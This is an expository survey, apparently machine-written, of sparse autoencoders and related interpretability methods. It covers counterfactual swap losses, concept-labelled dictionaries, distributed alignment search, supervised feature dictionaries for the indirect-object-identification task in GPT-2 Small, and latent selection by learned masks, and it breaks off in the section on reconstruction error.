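# Sparse dictionaries trained with partial supervision: counterfactual losses, concept labels and bottlenecks

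## Sparse dictionaries, counterfactual swaps and three kinds of added supervision

A sparse dictionary is a tool for examining the internal workings of a neural network. It rewrites the vector of numbers that the network computes at an intermediate step as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to something a person can name, such as a country or a writing style. They normally train these dictionaries without labels, which can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, but the patterns often fail to match the particular variable a researcher wants to locate and change. Several groups have therefore added limited supervision to the training. It is an open question whether the resulting dictionaries can locate known variables as well as fully supervised methods do and still reveal unforeseen ones.

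### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes an *activation*, a vector of d numbers; in the open model Llama2-7B, d is 4,096. The single entries of this vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

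The usual explanation is *superposition*. The network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space (a particular combination of neurons), and these directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once. The activation at the word "Paris" would then be a sum of directions for being in France, being a capital and so on, each scaled by a strength. The strong form of the idea, that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from one large shared dictionary, is still a hypothesis.

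### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions from a large collection of activations and nothing else. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation a into a longer vector f:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

Each of the m entries of f is the strength of one *latent*, a unit of the dictionary. W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The number of latents m is larger than d, often many times larger. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

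$$\hat a = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\, d_j + b_{dec}$$

Here d_j is the direction that latent j adds, f_j is its strength on this input, and b_dec is a learned offset. Training minimizes

$$L_{SAE} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, multiplied by a weight α that the researcher picks. Raising α leaves fewer latents active, which makes the reconstruction easier to read but loses more information. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) also fixes the length of each d_j at one. Otherwise, the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest latents on each input.

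This loss has no term for countries or languages, and it doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation afterwards. Suppose the activation has a component of size c along some unit direction, at right angles to every other direction in use. A latent for that direction with strength f adds (c − f)² + αf to the loss, which is smallest at f = c − α/2, or at f = 0 if c is below α/2. The SAE therefore leaves out a variable whose effect on the activation is small enough, however much the model's answer depends on it. It also understates the strength of the variables it keeps, an effect known as shrinkage.

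Correlation causes a different problem. Suppose "in France" and "French-speaking" nearly always occur together, and each adds a direction of length one, at right angles to the other. When both are present, separate latents incur a total penalty of 2α. A single merged latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, has strength √2 and gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41α. The penalty therefore favors the merged latent, although a researcher who wants to change the country and leave the language alone needs two.

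Makelov and colleagues describe the SAE loss as only a substitute for the real goal of finding meaningful features. In practice, according to *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), one concept is split across several latents, and one latent responds to several unrelated concepts. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the splitting with a publicly released SAE for a Llama 3 model. The best single latent distinguished text with a labelled concept from text without it 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With that latent removed, the next best was still right 70% of the time. The paper also cites earlier work in which SAEs with the same data, architecture and target layer learned different features, which makes it hard to treat any one SAE as a list of the features the model itself uses.

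A large dictionary does not guarantee coverage either. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on a vision model, using the ImageNet photo collection, and then looked for concepts from two ImageNet-related lists. The SAE lacked 27% of the concepts on one list and 45% of those on the other. These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat, because the tool they used gives each latent only its best-fitting concept, so a concept that is never better than second best counts as missing.

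### Swapping part of an activation

To say that a latent "is" the country variable, a researcher needs to test what the model does with it. The standard test is the *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of the activation on one input with the same part computed on another. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on this test, includes facts about cities.

In a counterfactual swap, the *base* input might be "People in Paris speak", which the model completes with "French", and the *source* input might be a sentence about Tokyo. We run the model on the source and record the activation at the city's name. We then run it on the base and, at the same layer, replace only the part of the Paris activation that supposedly holds the country with the corresponding part from Tokyo. If the model still answers "French", the swapped part carries the country separately from the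 language. If it answers "Japanese", the swap has changed the language too. With the same swap, a prompt that asks for Paris's country should yield "Japan"; if it doesn't, the swapped part was not the country variable.

The right answer after a swap depends on the hypothesis under test. Someone who thinks the model stores country and language as separate variables expects "French". Someone who thinks it works out the language from the country expects "Japanese". Researchers write the hypothesis down as a small causal model, a diagram of named variables with a rule for computing each from the others, and perform the same swap there to obtain the expected answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives that answer:

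$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network's answer after the swap} = \text{causal model's answer after the swap}\,\big]$$

where the sum runs over N pairs of a base b and a source s, and the bracket counts 1 when the answers agree and 0 otherwise.

If every test prompt asked for the variable being swapped, a researcher could do very well by replacing the entire activation. Huang and colleagues therefore compute two scores. *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and *Iso* is the share that leave the other attributes alone. The benchmark score is the average of the two, and replacing the whole activation scores only about 40%. High scores on both may be impossible for some pairs of attributes. In Llama2-7B, none of the five supervised methods they tried could separate country from language, although language and continent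 could be separated. This could reflect how the model stores its knowledge, in which case no dictionary could separate country from language.

### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention swaps part of a network's internal state, and that part need not be a set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that has two hidden units and computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of both.

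Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Moving the source's p into the base should change the answer from false to true. Swapping the first hidden unit raises the network's output score only from −1.20 to −0.26, and any score at or below zero means false. Undoing the 20-degree rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives a score of 0.08, so the answer is true. The hidden layer encodes p along a direction that mixes the two units.

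Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. In its simplest form it has an orthogonal d × d matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and a number k that the researcher chooses. The first k rotated coordinates are the proposed home of the variable. Write U for the first k columns of Q, and a_b and a_s for the base and source activations. The swap produces

$$\tilde a = a_b + U U^{\top}(a_s - a_b)$$

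which has the source's values on the k chosen coordinates and the base's values on all the others. The model then runs on from ã, and training adjusts Q to minimize

$$L_{DAS} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{model's output from } \tilde a,\; y\big)$$

where y is the expected answer after the swap and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. The model itself stays frozen. Since only U matters for the swap, Huang and colleagues save computation by learning those k columns alone. They also add a second loss term for prompts whose answer should stay put, so that training covers both halves of their score. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalizes the rotation to any learned invertible map and sets aside an extra subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

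The gain over single neurons can be large. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS located the two intermediate judgements with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. Such accuracies should be interpreted with care, because DAS can score above chance even on a network with random weights if the layer is wide enough.

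DAS and SAEs have complementary weaknesses. DAS needs a named variable and a set of swaps with known answers, and it leaves the rest of the activation unexplained. An SAE covers the whole activation and doesn't need a variable named in advance. But when *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for locating known variables, DAS did best and SAE latents did no better than plain neurons.

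### Adding supervision to the dictionary

A *hybrid dictionary* keeps the SAE's two terms and adds at least one more:

$$L = \underbrace{\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\alpha\lVert f\rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda\, L_{sup}$$

L_sup is a supervised loss and λ is its weight. When λ = 0, the model is an ordinary SAE. The supervised term usually applies to a small set of latents, and the remaining *free latents* receive no labels. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues use six supervised latents and 10,000 free ones.

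Actual training recipes depart from this general formula. Yang and colleagues train on reconstruction and sparsity first and strengthen the supervision later, because using the full objective from the start gave unstable results. Kulkarni and colleagues use no λ and minimize their losses in alternation.

Adding a supervised term to sparse coding predates language models. *Supervised Dictionary Learning* (2008) added a classification term to the reconstruction term, and *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) generalized the approach to tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. These dictionaries described signals such as images rather than the activations of another network.

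L_sup takes three main forms. A *counterfactual swap loss* carries the DAS objective over to latents. The researcher encodes the base and the source, copies the strengths of a chosen set of latents from source to base, decodes, and lets the model run on:

$$L_{sup} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{model's output from } W_{dec}\tilde f + b_{dec},\; y\big)$$

where W_dec has the directions d_j as its columns and f̃ is the base's latent vector with the copied entries. One difference from DAS matters in practice. A rotation loses nothing when one applies it and then undoes it, whereas an SAE's reconstruction always carries some error, and that error enters the model together with the swap. A wrong answer may then reflect a poor reconstruction and say little about the chosen latents.

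With *concept labels on chosen latents*, the researcher reserves one latent, called a *concept slot*, for each named concept and trains it to be active when the concept is present. Yang and colleagues treat the slots as a classifier and compute the cross-entropy between their strengths and the correct label. Härle and colleagues map every latent's strength to the range from 0 to 1 so that it can be compared directly with a label. The main worry is *leakage*, where information about the concept stays in latents not assigned to it. To reduce leakage, Yang and colleagues penalize correlation between slots and free latents, and *Concept-SAE* (2025) uses staged training. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) goes further towards full supervision. It starts from a predefined sparse concept structure and trains only a decoder, which removes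 the need for a sparsity penalty.

A *bottleneck constraint* comes from concept bottleneck models, classifiers in which all the information behind a prediction must pass through a layer of units for named concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues attach such a layer to a vision SAE after deleting its least useful latents. The user supplies a list of concept names, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, supplies the training targets, so no hand-labelled images are needed. The bottleneck in this hybrid is only partial, because information can also reach the reconstruction through the retained SAE latents. This makes the constraint similar to supervision with concept labels, with no sharp border between the two.

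| Form of supervision | Data it needs | What training pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual swap loss | Pairs of base and source inputs, each with the expected answer after the swap | Copying the chosen latents changes the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts |
| Concept labels on chosen latents | Inputs with a label for each concept of interest | Each concept slot is active when its concept is present |
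| Bottleneck constraint | A list of concept names, and a way to score inputs against them | Units of an added layer match the scores and help rebuild the activation |

The forms of supervision differ in how much they reveal about the model and how much work they require. A swap loss depends on the model's output, so training can lower it only through information that affects what the model does. It also requires the most work, because someone has to know the correct answer to every swap and each training step has to run part of the model. Labels and concept names are easier to obtain, but a latent can track a label perfectly even if the model doesn't use the latent's direction. Yang and colleagues concede that the one-to-one match between slots and concepts results from their training objective and need not reflect how the model organizes the information.

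### Two standards of success

A hybrid dictionary has to meet two standards. One is that it should locate known variables accurately. Swapping the latents assigned to a variable on new inputs should change the answers that depend on that variable and no others, about as reliably as a fully supervised method does. The comparison can be with DAS or with a dictionary built entirely from labels, like the one Makelov and colleagues made for a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name.

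The hybrid's free latents should also still find concepts nobody labelled. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a trade-off between two older tools. A concept bottleneck model guarantees a unit for every listed concept but cannot discover others, while an SAE can discover new concepts but does not guarantee a unit for any particular one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since setting λ to zero preserves whatever discovery the SAE was capable of, and deleting the free latents leaves a purely supervised method. A hybrid is worth the added complexity only if the same trained weights meet both requirements, and a good score on the labelled concepts is no evidence that the free latents can find unlabelled ones.

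## Building a fully supervised dictionary for a known task

When researchers already know which variables a model uses for a task, they can build a sparse dictionary from labels alone, with one direction for each value of each variable. This *supervised feature dictionary* shows how well a few directions can describe and control the model on that task, so researchers can use it as a benchmark for dictionaries trained with fewer labels or none. Makelov and colleagues built one in 2024 and found that ordinary SAEs performed much worse. Better-tuned SAEs closed much of the gap within the year, though under conditions that favored them.

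### The task and its three attributes

The task is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", a model should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the book. Three attributes describe such a sentence: the indirect object's name (Mary), the subject's name (John, which appears twice) and whether the indirect object's name comes first or second (the order). Starting with "When John and Mary" would reverse the order but keep both names.

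Makelov and colleagues chose this task because Wang and colleagues had already worked out how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, solves it. Wang's team found that the model uses 26 *attention heads*, components that move information from one token position to another. Some heads detect the repeated name and its position. Others pass this signal to the *name movers*, which copy the other name, not the repeated one, to the end of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues took the three attributes from this account, along with the places in the model to look for them.

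GPT-2 Small predicts the right name in about 91% of the test sentences. Makelov and colleagues also track the *logit difference*, the model's score for the indirect object minus its score for the subject. It averages about 3.3. A change that weakens the model's preference without reversing it lowers the logit difference but doesn't affect accuracy.

### Averages as directions

The construction starts with a choice of attributes and a location in the model, such as the output of one attention head. For each value of each attribute, we average the activations over all sentences with that value and subtract the average over all sentences:

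$$u_{i=v} = \frac{1}{|P_{i=v}|}\sum_{p\,\in\,P_{i=v}} a(p)\; -\; \bar a$$

Here P_{i=v} is the set of sentences in which attribute i has the value v, a(p) is the activation on sentence p, and ā is the overall mean. The example sentence then has the reconstruction

$$\hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{IO first}}$$

Every reconstruction uses exactly three directions, each at a fixed strength. An SAE can vary the strength of its latents, but fixed strengths are enough here because a name is either in the sentence or it isn't. Makelov and colleagues computed the averages from 20,000 sentences and built a separate dictionary for each location. With 216 names, each dictionary has fewer than 500 directions. Unlike DAS, the method doesn't train on swaps.

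To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, we subtract one direction and add another:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Anna}}$$

Suppose that activations have only two entries and that the overall mean is (1, 1). Sentences with Mary as the indirect object average (3, 1), and those with Anna average (1, 4). The two directions are then (2, 0) and (0, 3). If a particular Mary sentence has the activation (3.2, 0.9), the edit gives

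$$(3.2,\ 0.9) - (2,\ 0) + (0,\ 3) = (1.2,\ 3.9)$$

The original activation differed from the Mary average by (0.2, −0.1), and the edited activation differs from the Anna average by the same amount. The edit therefore keeps whatever else the activation encodes about this sentence, including the subject and the order, as long as the averages isolate the indirect object.

The averages isolate an attribute's contribution when the attributes vary independently. The Mary sentences then contain every subject and both orders in the usual proportions, so subtracting the overall mean removes the contribution of subject and order. When two attributes are correlated, the average for one also includes part of the other's contribution. Suppose a layer stores only a city's country, as +1 for France and −1 for Japan along one direction, with equally many sentences about each, and a language label, French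 or Japanese, matches the country in 90% of sentences. The sentences labelled French average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the method assigns French a direction of length 0.8, although the layer stores nothing about language. Editing the language from French to Japanese would shift the activation by 1.6, which is most of the way from France to Japan, a distance of 2.

The least-squares variant avoids this by fitting all the directions together:

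$$\min_{u}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big\lVert a(p_k) - \bar a - \sum_i u_{i=v_i(p_k)}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

where v_i(p_k) is the value of attribute i in sentence k. If C is a table with a row per sentence, a column per attribute value, and a 1 wherever the sentence has that value, and A holds the centered activations as rows, the solution is U = (CᵀC)⁺CᵀA, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. Each direction now equals the average of what remains after subtracting the directions of all the *other* attributes. In the example, the country gets its full ±1 and the language gets zero. Makelov and colleagues used plain averages for IOI, where the attributes are independent, but they recommend least squares in general. Plain averages do have one convenient property: if a linear classifier cannot read an attribute from the activation at all, its directions shrink to zero as the data grow, so including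 an irrelevant attribute by mistake does little harm.

Choosing the wrong attributes does more harm. Makelov and colleagues tried describing each sentence by its first, second and third name. Those names determine all three original attributes, yet the dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly. This is probably because a sum with one term per name cannot express that two of the names match, which is what the model's heads detect. They also tried giving each combination of name and position its own direction, so that "Mary, first" and "Mary, second" were separate. The reconstructions were nearly the same as with the original three attributes, and the new directions largely reproduced the simpler ones from those attributes.

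### Three tests on GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues compared the supervised dictionary with two kinds of SAE, both trained to reconstruct activations at the same heads. They trained the *task SAEs* on activations from IOI sentences and the *general-text SAEs* on activations from web pages.

**Sufficiency and necessity.** If a reconstruction contains everything the task needs, the model should still prefer the right name when â replaces a. To test the converse, the researchers removed the reconstruction and kept only its error, replacing a with ā + (a − â). The mean ā preserves what all IOI sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and erases the particular names. If the error a − â contains nothing useful, the model should now do as badly as it does with ā alone. They scored this as

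$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{error}}|}{|L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{clean}}|}$$

where the L's are average logit differences with ā alone, with ā plus the error, and with no intervention. The supervised dictionary did well on both halves of the test with only three active directions. The task SAEs, most of which had up to 25 active latents per activation, were clearly worse but usable, and the general-text SAEs were worse again.

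**Sparse control.** This test asks how few latents one has to exchange to change a single attribute. The base and source sentences differ only in that attribute, and the ideal edit replaces the base activation a_b with the source activation a_s. For an SAE, the researchers looked for a set R of latents to remove and a set S of latents to add, at most k in total, that bring the edited activation as close as possible to a_s:

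$$\min_{R,\,S}\ \Big\lVert a_b - \sum_{j\in R} f_j(a_b)\,d_j + \sum_{j\in S} f_j(a_s)\,d_j - a_s\Big\rVert_2$$

A greedy algorithm makes this choice separately for each sentence, so an SAE doesn't need one fixed latent for Mary. The score is the share of sentences on which the model predicts the same next token after the edit as after the true swap. A second measure records how much of the original reconstruction the edit removed. This is needed because, in a dictionary with a separate latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and order, exchanging one latent could overwrite the whole reconstruction without separating any attributes.

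With the supervised dictionary, replacing one direction in the activation with another agreed with the true swap more than 80% of the time for the indirect object and the order. Results for the subject were less informative, because the unedited activation already agreed with the true swap in most cases. Edits with the task SAEs were weaker, even though they could exchange 2, 4 or 6 latents. They could change the order but had only slight success with the indirect object, and the best of them removed more of the reconstruction than the supervised edits did. The general-text SAEs often needed edits of 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect. Edits of that size could discard nearly the whole reconstruction, and some still failed.

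To test how much of this control came from the learned directions, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, so that only the encoder and the offsets could adapt. These did much worse than normal task SAEs, so the normal ones had learned useful directions. But the frozen-decoder SAEs did about as well as the general-text SAEs, so a general-text dictionary offered no more control over this task than random directions with an encoder and offsets trained on task data.

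*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison. The researchers had found a link between a plural-noun feature and a later feature that promotes a plural verb. They removed an SAE's 1,024 latents one at a time from the attention head responsible for the link. Removing a latent weakened the link by more than half for about 11.0% of the latents, compared with 11.6% of random directions, and the researchers abandoned those SAEs. The result concerns one head, but it shows why a dictionary's effect on a model means little without a random baseline.

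**Interpretability.** For each latent, the researchers searched for a simple description of the sentences that activate it. The candidates included single names in a given role, a name combined with its position, groups of names, and gender. They scored each match with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of activating sentences that fit the description) and *recall* (the share of fitting sentences that activate the latent):

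$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Many latents in both kinds of SAE had an F1 above 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67. One latent responded to indirect-object names starting with "E", and on ordinary web text it was active just before words starting with "E". The descriptions also had some causal support. In the task SAEs, keeping only the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it.

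The SAEs thus did better on interpretability than on control. The difference was clearest in the general-text SAEs, which had many latents with good descriptions but gave little control over the attributes described. A researcher who judged these SAEs by their descriptions alone would have overestimated how well they located the variables.

The supervised dictionary passes the interpretability test by construction, so Makelov and colleagues gave it a harder test, which was to explain attention scores. An attention head decides where to attend by taking the dot product of a *query* vector at the current token with a *key* vector at each earlier token. Writing both vectors as sums of labelled directions splits this score into one term per pair of directions. Most terms were close to zero, and Wang's account predicts most of the large ones. One new finding was that a name mover in layer 10 also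 reduced its attention to the *indirect object*, the name it is supposed to copy, and relied on the order of the two names to tell them apart. A dictionary with no free latents can therefore still reveal something unexpected about a model, but only in terms of the attributes its makers chose.

### Better-tuned SAEs

The control results above are from the first version of the paper and are now mainly of historical interest. Makelov and colleagues warned in that version that they had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively. In a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), they called their original way of choosing SAEs "unfair to SAEs". They adopted newer training recipes and, at each location, chose the sparsity penalty and training checkpoint that produced edits closest to the true source activations. They also tried *gated* SAEs, which compute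 separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and *top-k* SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty and keep k latents active per activation.

These changes made a large difference, and top-k SAEs could almost match the supervised features, as Makelov (2024) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. The comparison used k = 3, which gives a top-k SAE as many active latents as the supervised dictionary has active directions. Each edit exchanged two latents (one out, one in), which matches the size of a supervised edit. In the final 2025 version of the original paper, Makelov and colleagues describe gated and especially top-k SAEs as competitive with supervised dictionaries, and the standard design with the ℓ1 penalty as markedly worse.

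The researchers selected these SAEs using pairs of sentences that differ in one known attribute, which is a form of supervision even though the training loss contained none. The most flexible editing method also uses each sentence's true source activation to pick latents. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* reports a non-trivial loss of performance when the researchers had to edit with latents already matched to the attribute. The stronger result therefore shows that a good task SAE can express an edit in two latents, but not that the same latent represents "Mary" in every sentence, as someone trying to locate a variable would want.

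Success also depends on the training data. On a second GPT-2 Small task, where the model must continue a range of years with a later year, exchanging two latents of a task SAE matched the target predictions 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit. Makelov and colleagues also tried top-k SAEs trained on general data, using a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories. Each prompt mentioned an animal and a sport that a child loved. The supervised directions recovered most of the effect of a true swap. When they were used to edit the animal, the new animal scored highest among the six possible animals in 73% of cases, compared with 77% for the true swap. Exchanging up to eight SAE latents did not recover the full effect of the supervised edits.

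A hybrid dictionary should therefore be compared with a well-tuned top-k SAE, since beating the standard SAEs of early 2024 is easy and proves little. A hybrid has the most to gain when the SAE is trained on general data, because discovery matters there and control remained weak.

### Feature occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues also used the supervised dictionary to help explain how SAEs miss known variables. They describe two patterns, both in the queries of the layer-10 name mover.

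In *feature occlusion*, an SAE learns latents for one attribute but few for another that is slightly weaker. This head's queries contain both the indirect-object name and the subject name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the model relies on them about equally. The supervised directions for the indirect object are a little longer than those for the subject. At the most favorable sparsity penalty, the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 81–85% of the indirect-object names, but for only 5–10% of the subject names. Larger dictionaries hardly helped. Even with up to 8,192 latents and 100,000 training sentences, the SAEs never had latents for more than 22 of the 216 subject names.

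To test whether the difference in length was responsible, they used the supervised dictionary to shrink the stronger attribute in the activations:

$$a_\beta = a - \beta\, u_{\text{IO}}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

They then trained new SAEs on the altered activations. As β rose from 0 to 1, fewer indirect-object names and more subject names had a good latent. The subject directions had not changed, so the effect depended on their size relative to the indirect-object directions. A toy dataset of random vectors with matching lengths showed the same pattern, although there it faded when the researchers accepted lower F1 scores.

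*Over-splitting* affects the order, which has only two values, so an ideal dictionary would need at most two latents for it. The SAEs instead learned ten or more, each active on a small group of sentences that shared the same order but had no other evident connection. Retraining with other random seeds or other data produced similar latents more often than chance, so overfitting to one dataset does not fully explain the splitting.

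A toy model suggests that the loss itself favors splitting. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two overlapping clouds in 100 dimensions. They compared the intuitively correct SAE, which has one latent pointing at the center of each cloud, with an SAE of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the same clouds. The random SAE had a lower total loss at every sparsity penalty they tried, because many latents can capture part of each point's deviation from its center, while two can rebuild only the centers. More data would not remove this advantage, because the comparison estimates the loss for unlimited data.

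The researchers point out that over-splitting need not be an error, since a two-valued attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of what the model computes, but it is still a failure for someone who wants to find the order and change it. The tuned SAEs seem to have the same problem. Their latents resembled the supervised directions fairly closely for the indirect object but much less for the order, which the researchers attribute to splitting.

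Added supervision should help with both failures. A swap loss penalizes a dictionary for missing the subject name when the model's answer depends on it, even if the name's direction is short. A label for the order favors a single latent that is active on every sentence with that order, whereas the SAE loss favors many latents that each cover some of those sentences. Reserving a concept slot for each attribute would directly encourage one latent per attribute. But this supervision helps only with attributes someone has listed, so a weak variable that nobody has thought of can remain hidden behind a stronger one.

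### Limits of the yardstick and attempts to extend it

A supervised dictionary needs the right attributes in advance. For IOI they came from a detailed earlier study of the model, and few tasks have one. Several sets of attributes may also fit equally well, as the version with joined names and positions did, so an SAE that differs from the chosen directions is not necessarily wrong. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the risk of judging an SAE unfairly this way. Their sentences follow a few fixed templates, and a good score on them covers only one narrow task. The supervised dictionary also cannot measure how well an SAE discovers unlabelled concepts, since it contains none.

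Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, tried to remove the need for a prior study. For each attribute, they take 250 pairs of sentences that differ only in that attribute's value. They then use gradients to estimate, for every connection between attention heads, how much the logit difference would change if that connection carried the other sentence's activation. They check the connections with the largest estimates by direct intervention, then use them to choose where to build the dictionary. They compute the dictionary's directions by least squares and, because some attributes are not simply on or off, also fit a strength for each direction on each sentence.

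Venhoff and colleagues also avoid training new SAEs by reusing public ones trained on the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Makelov and colleagues had trained a separate SAE for each head's queries, keys, values and outputs, which is impractical for a large model. To reconstruct one head's output, Venhoff and colleagues take the latents active in the residual stream, keep those that align with that output better than average, and refit their strengths.

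On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and its edits succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even 16 edits with latents from the public SAEs, which have about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, had limited success in changing the subject or the order. A second task was *induction*, in which a model continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. The supervised dictionaries for this task scored above 0.9 for sufficiency and necessity and above 80% on edits in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, 16 edits with SAE latents raised the success rate for one group of connections from 0% to between 40% and 50%. The larger SAEs generally did better than the smaller ones.

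*SAGE* therefore shows that the construction works beyond one carefully studied circuit, at least up to a model with about two billion parameters. It automates the search for locations, but the researchers still chose the attributes and wrote them into the sentence templates by hand, with only ten names for IOI. Its comparison with SAEs is less direct than the original one. The residual-stream SAEs were never trained on the output of a single head, so a failed edit may be due to the selection and refitting of latents as well as to the dictionary. These SAEs were also trained on general text, so their poor scores don't contradict the later success of task SAEs.

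IOI remains in use as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to audit GPT-2 Small on the task, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses IOI edits to test SAEs on several models. The second paper makes a useful change to the 2024 control test, in which the greedy algorithm could pick new latents for every sentence. It instead builds a single set of latents on one group of sentences, repeatedly adding the latent that most improves the success of the edits, and then tests that set on sentences with different templates and words. An edit succeeds only if the source's values make the model prefer the source's answer and a control edit leaves it preferring the original one.

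## Using counterfactual pairs to select features from a finished dictionary

A researcher can add supervision to a trained SAE without changing it. The encoder and decoder stay frozen, and the researcher uses pairs of base and source inputs only to choose which latents to swap for a given variable. This method takes the least compute of any way to apply a counterfactual loss to a dictionary. It also tests the dictionary, because if carefully selected latents still control a variable less precisely than DAS does, the SAE itself is probably part of the problem. In published comparisons the selected latents usually trail DAS, often by more than ten points, although some of that gap may come from the selection procedure.

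### Learning a mask

With m latents there are 2^m possible sets to swap, far too many to try. *Differential binary masking* searches among them by gradient descent. It gives each latent j a single learned number w_j and squashes it to a value between 0 and 1:

$$s_j = \sigma(w_j/T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w_j/T}}$$

T is a temperature that the researcher lowers during training. The swap then mixes the latent's strengths on the two inputs:

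$$\tilde f_j = (1-s_j)\,f_j(a_b) + s_j\,f_j(a_s)$$

An entry of 0 keeps the base's strength, and an entry of 1 copies the source's. Training adjusts only the w_j to lower the counterfactual swap loss computed from f̃.

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) lowers T steadily from 10 to 0.1 over 20 passes through the data. At T = 10, a latent with w_j = 0.5 has an entry of 0.51, so the swap blends base and source almost equally. The entry rises to 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.99 at T = 0.1, which is nearly a full swap. A latent with w_j = −0.5 ends at 0.01 and keeps the base's strength. Training needs the blended stage because a hard choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient to follow.

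As with DAS on RAVEL, the training pairs must include prompts whose answer should stay the same. Otherwise the mask could succeed by swapping every feature.

A mask learns only from latents that differ between the two inputs, since the gradient for w_j contains the factor

$$\frac{s_j(1-s_j)}{T}\,\big(f_j(a_s)-f_j(a_b)\big)$$

This is zero when the latent is inactive on both. Pairs without a Kenyan city therefore don't change the entry for a latent that responds only to Kenyan cities, and if the training data have no Kenyan city, the entry keeps its starting value. DAS has less of this problem because it learns a small set of directions that every input shares.

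Researchers more often choose latents by how closely their activity tracks a concept, which requires no swaps. But *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that changing a latent with a stronger association doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. Training a mask on swaps selects latents directly by their effect.

### What happens to the reconstruction error

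If the model continues from the decoded latents alone, it loses the reconstruction error for the base input, e_b = a_b − â_b, and may get a fact wrong even when the mask swaps no latents.

One remedy is to add the error back, which amounts to applying only the difference that the swap makes:

$$\tilde a = a_b + W_{dec}\big(\tilde f - f(a_b)\big)$$

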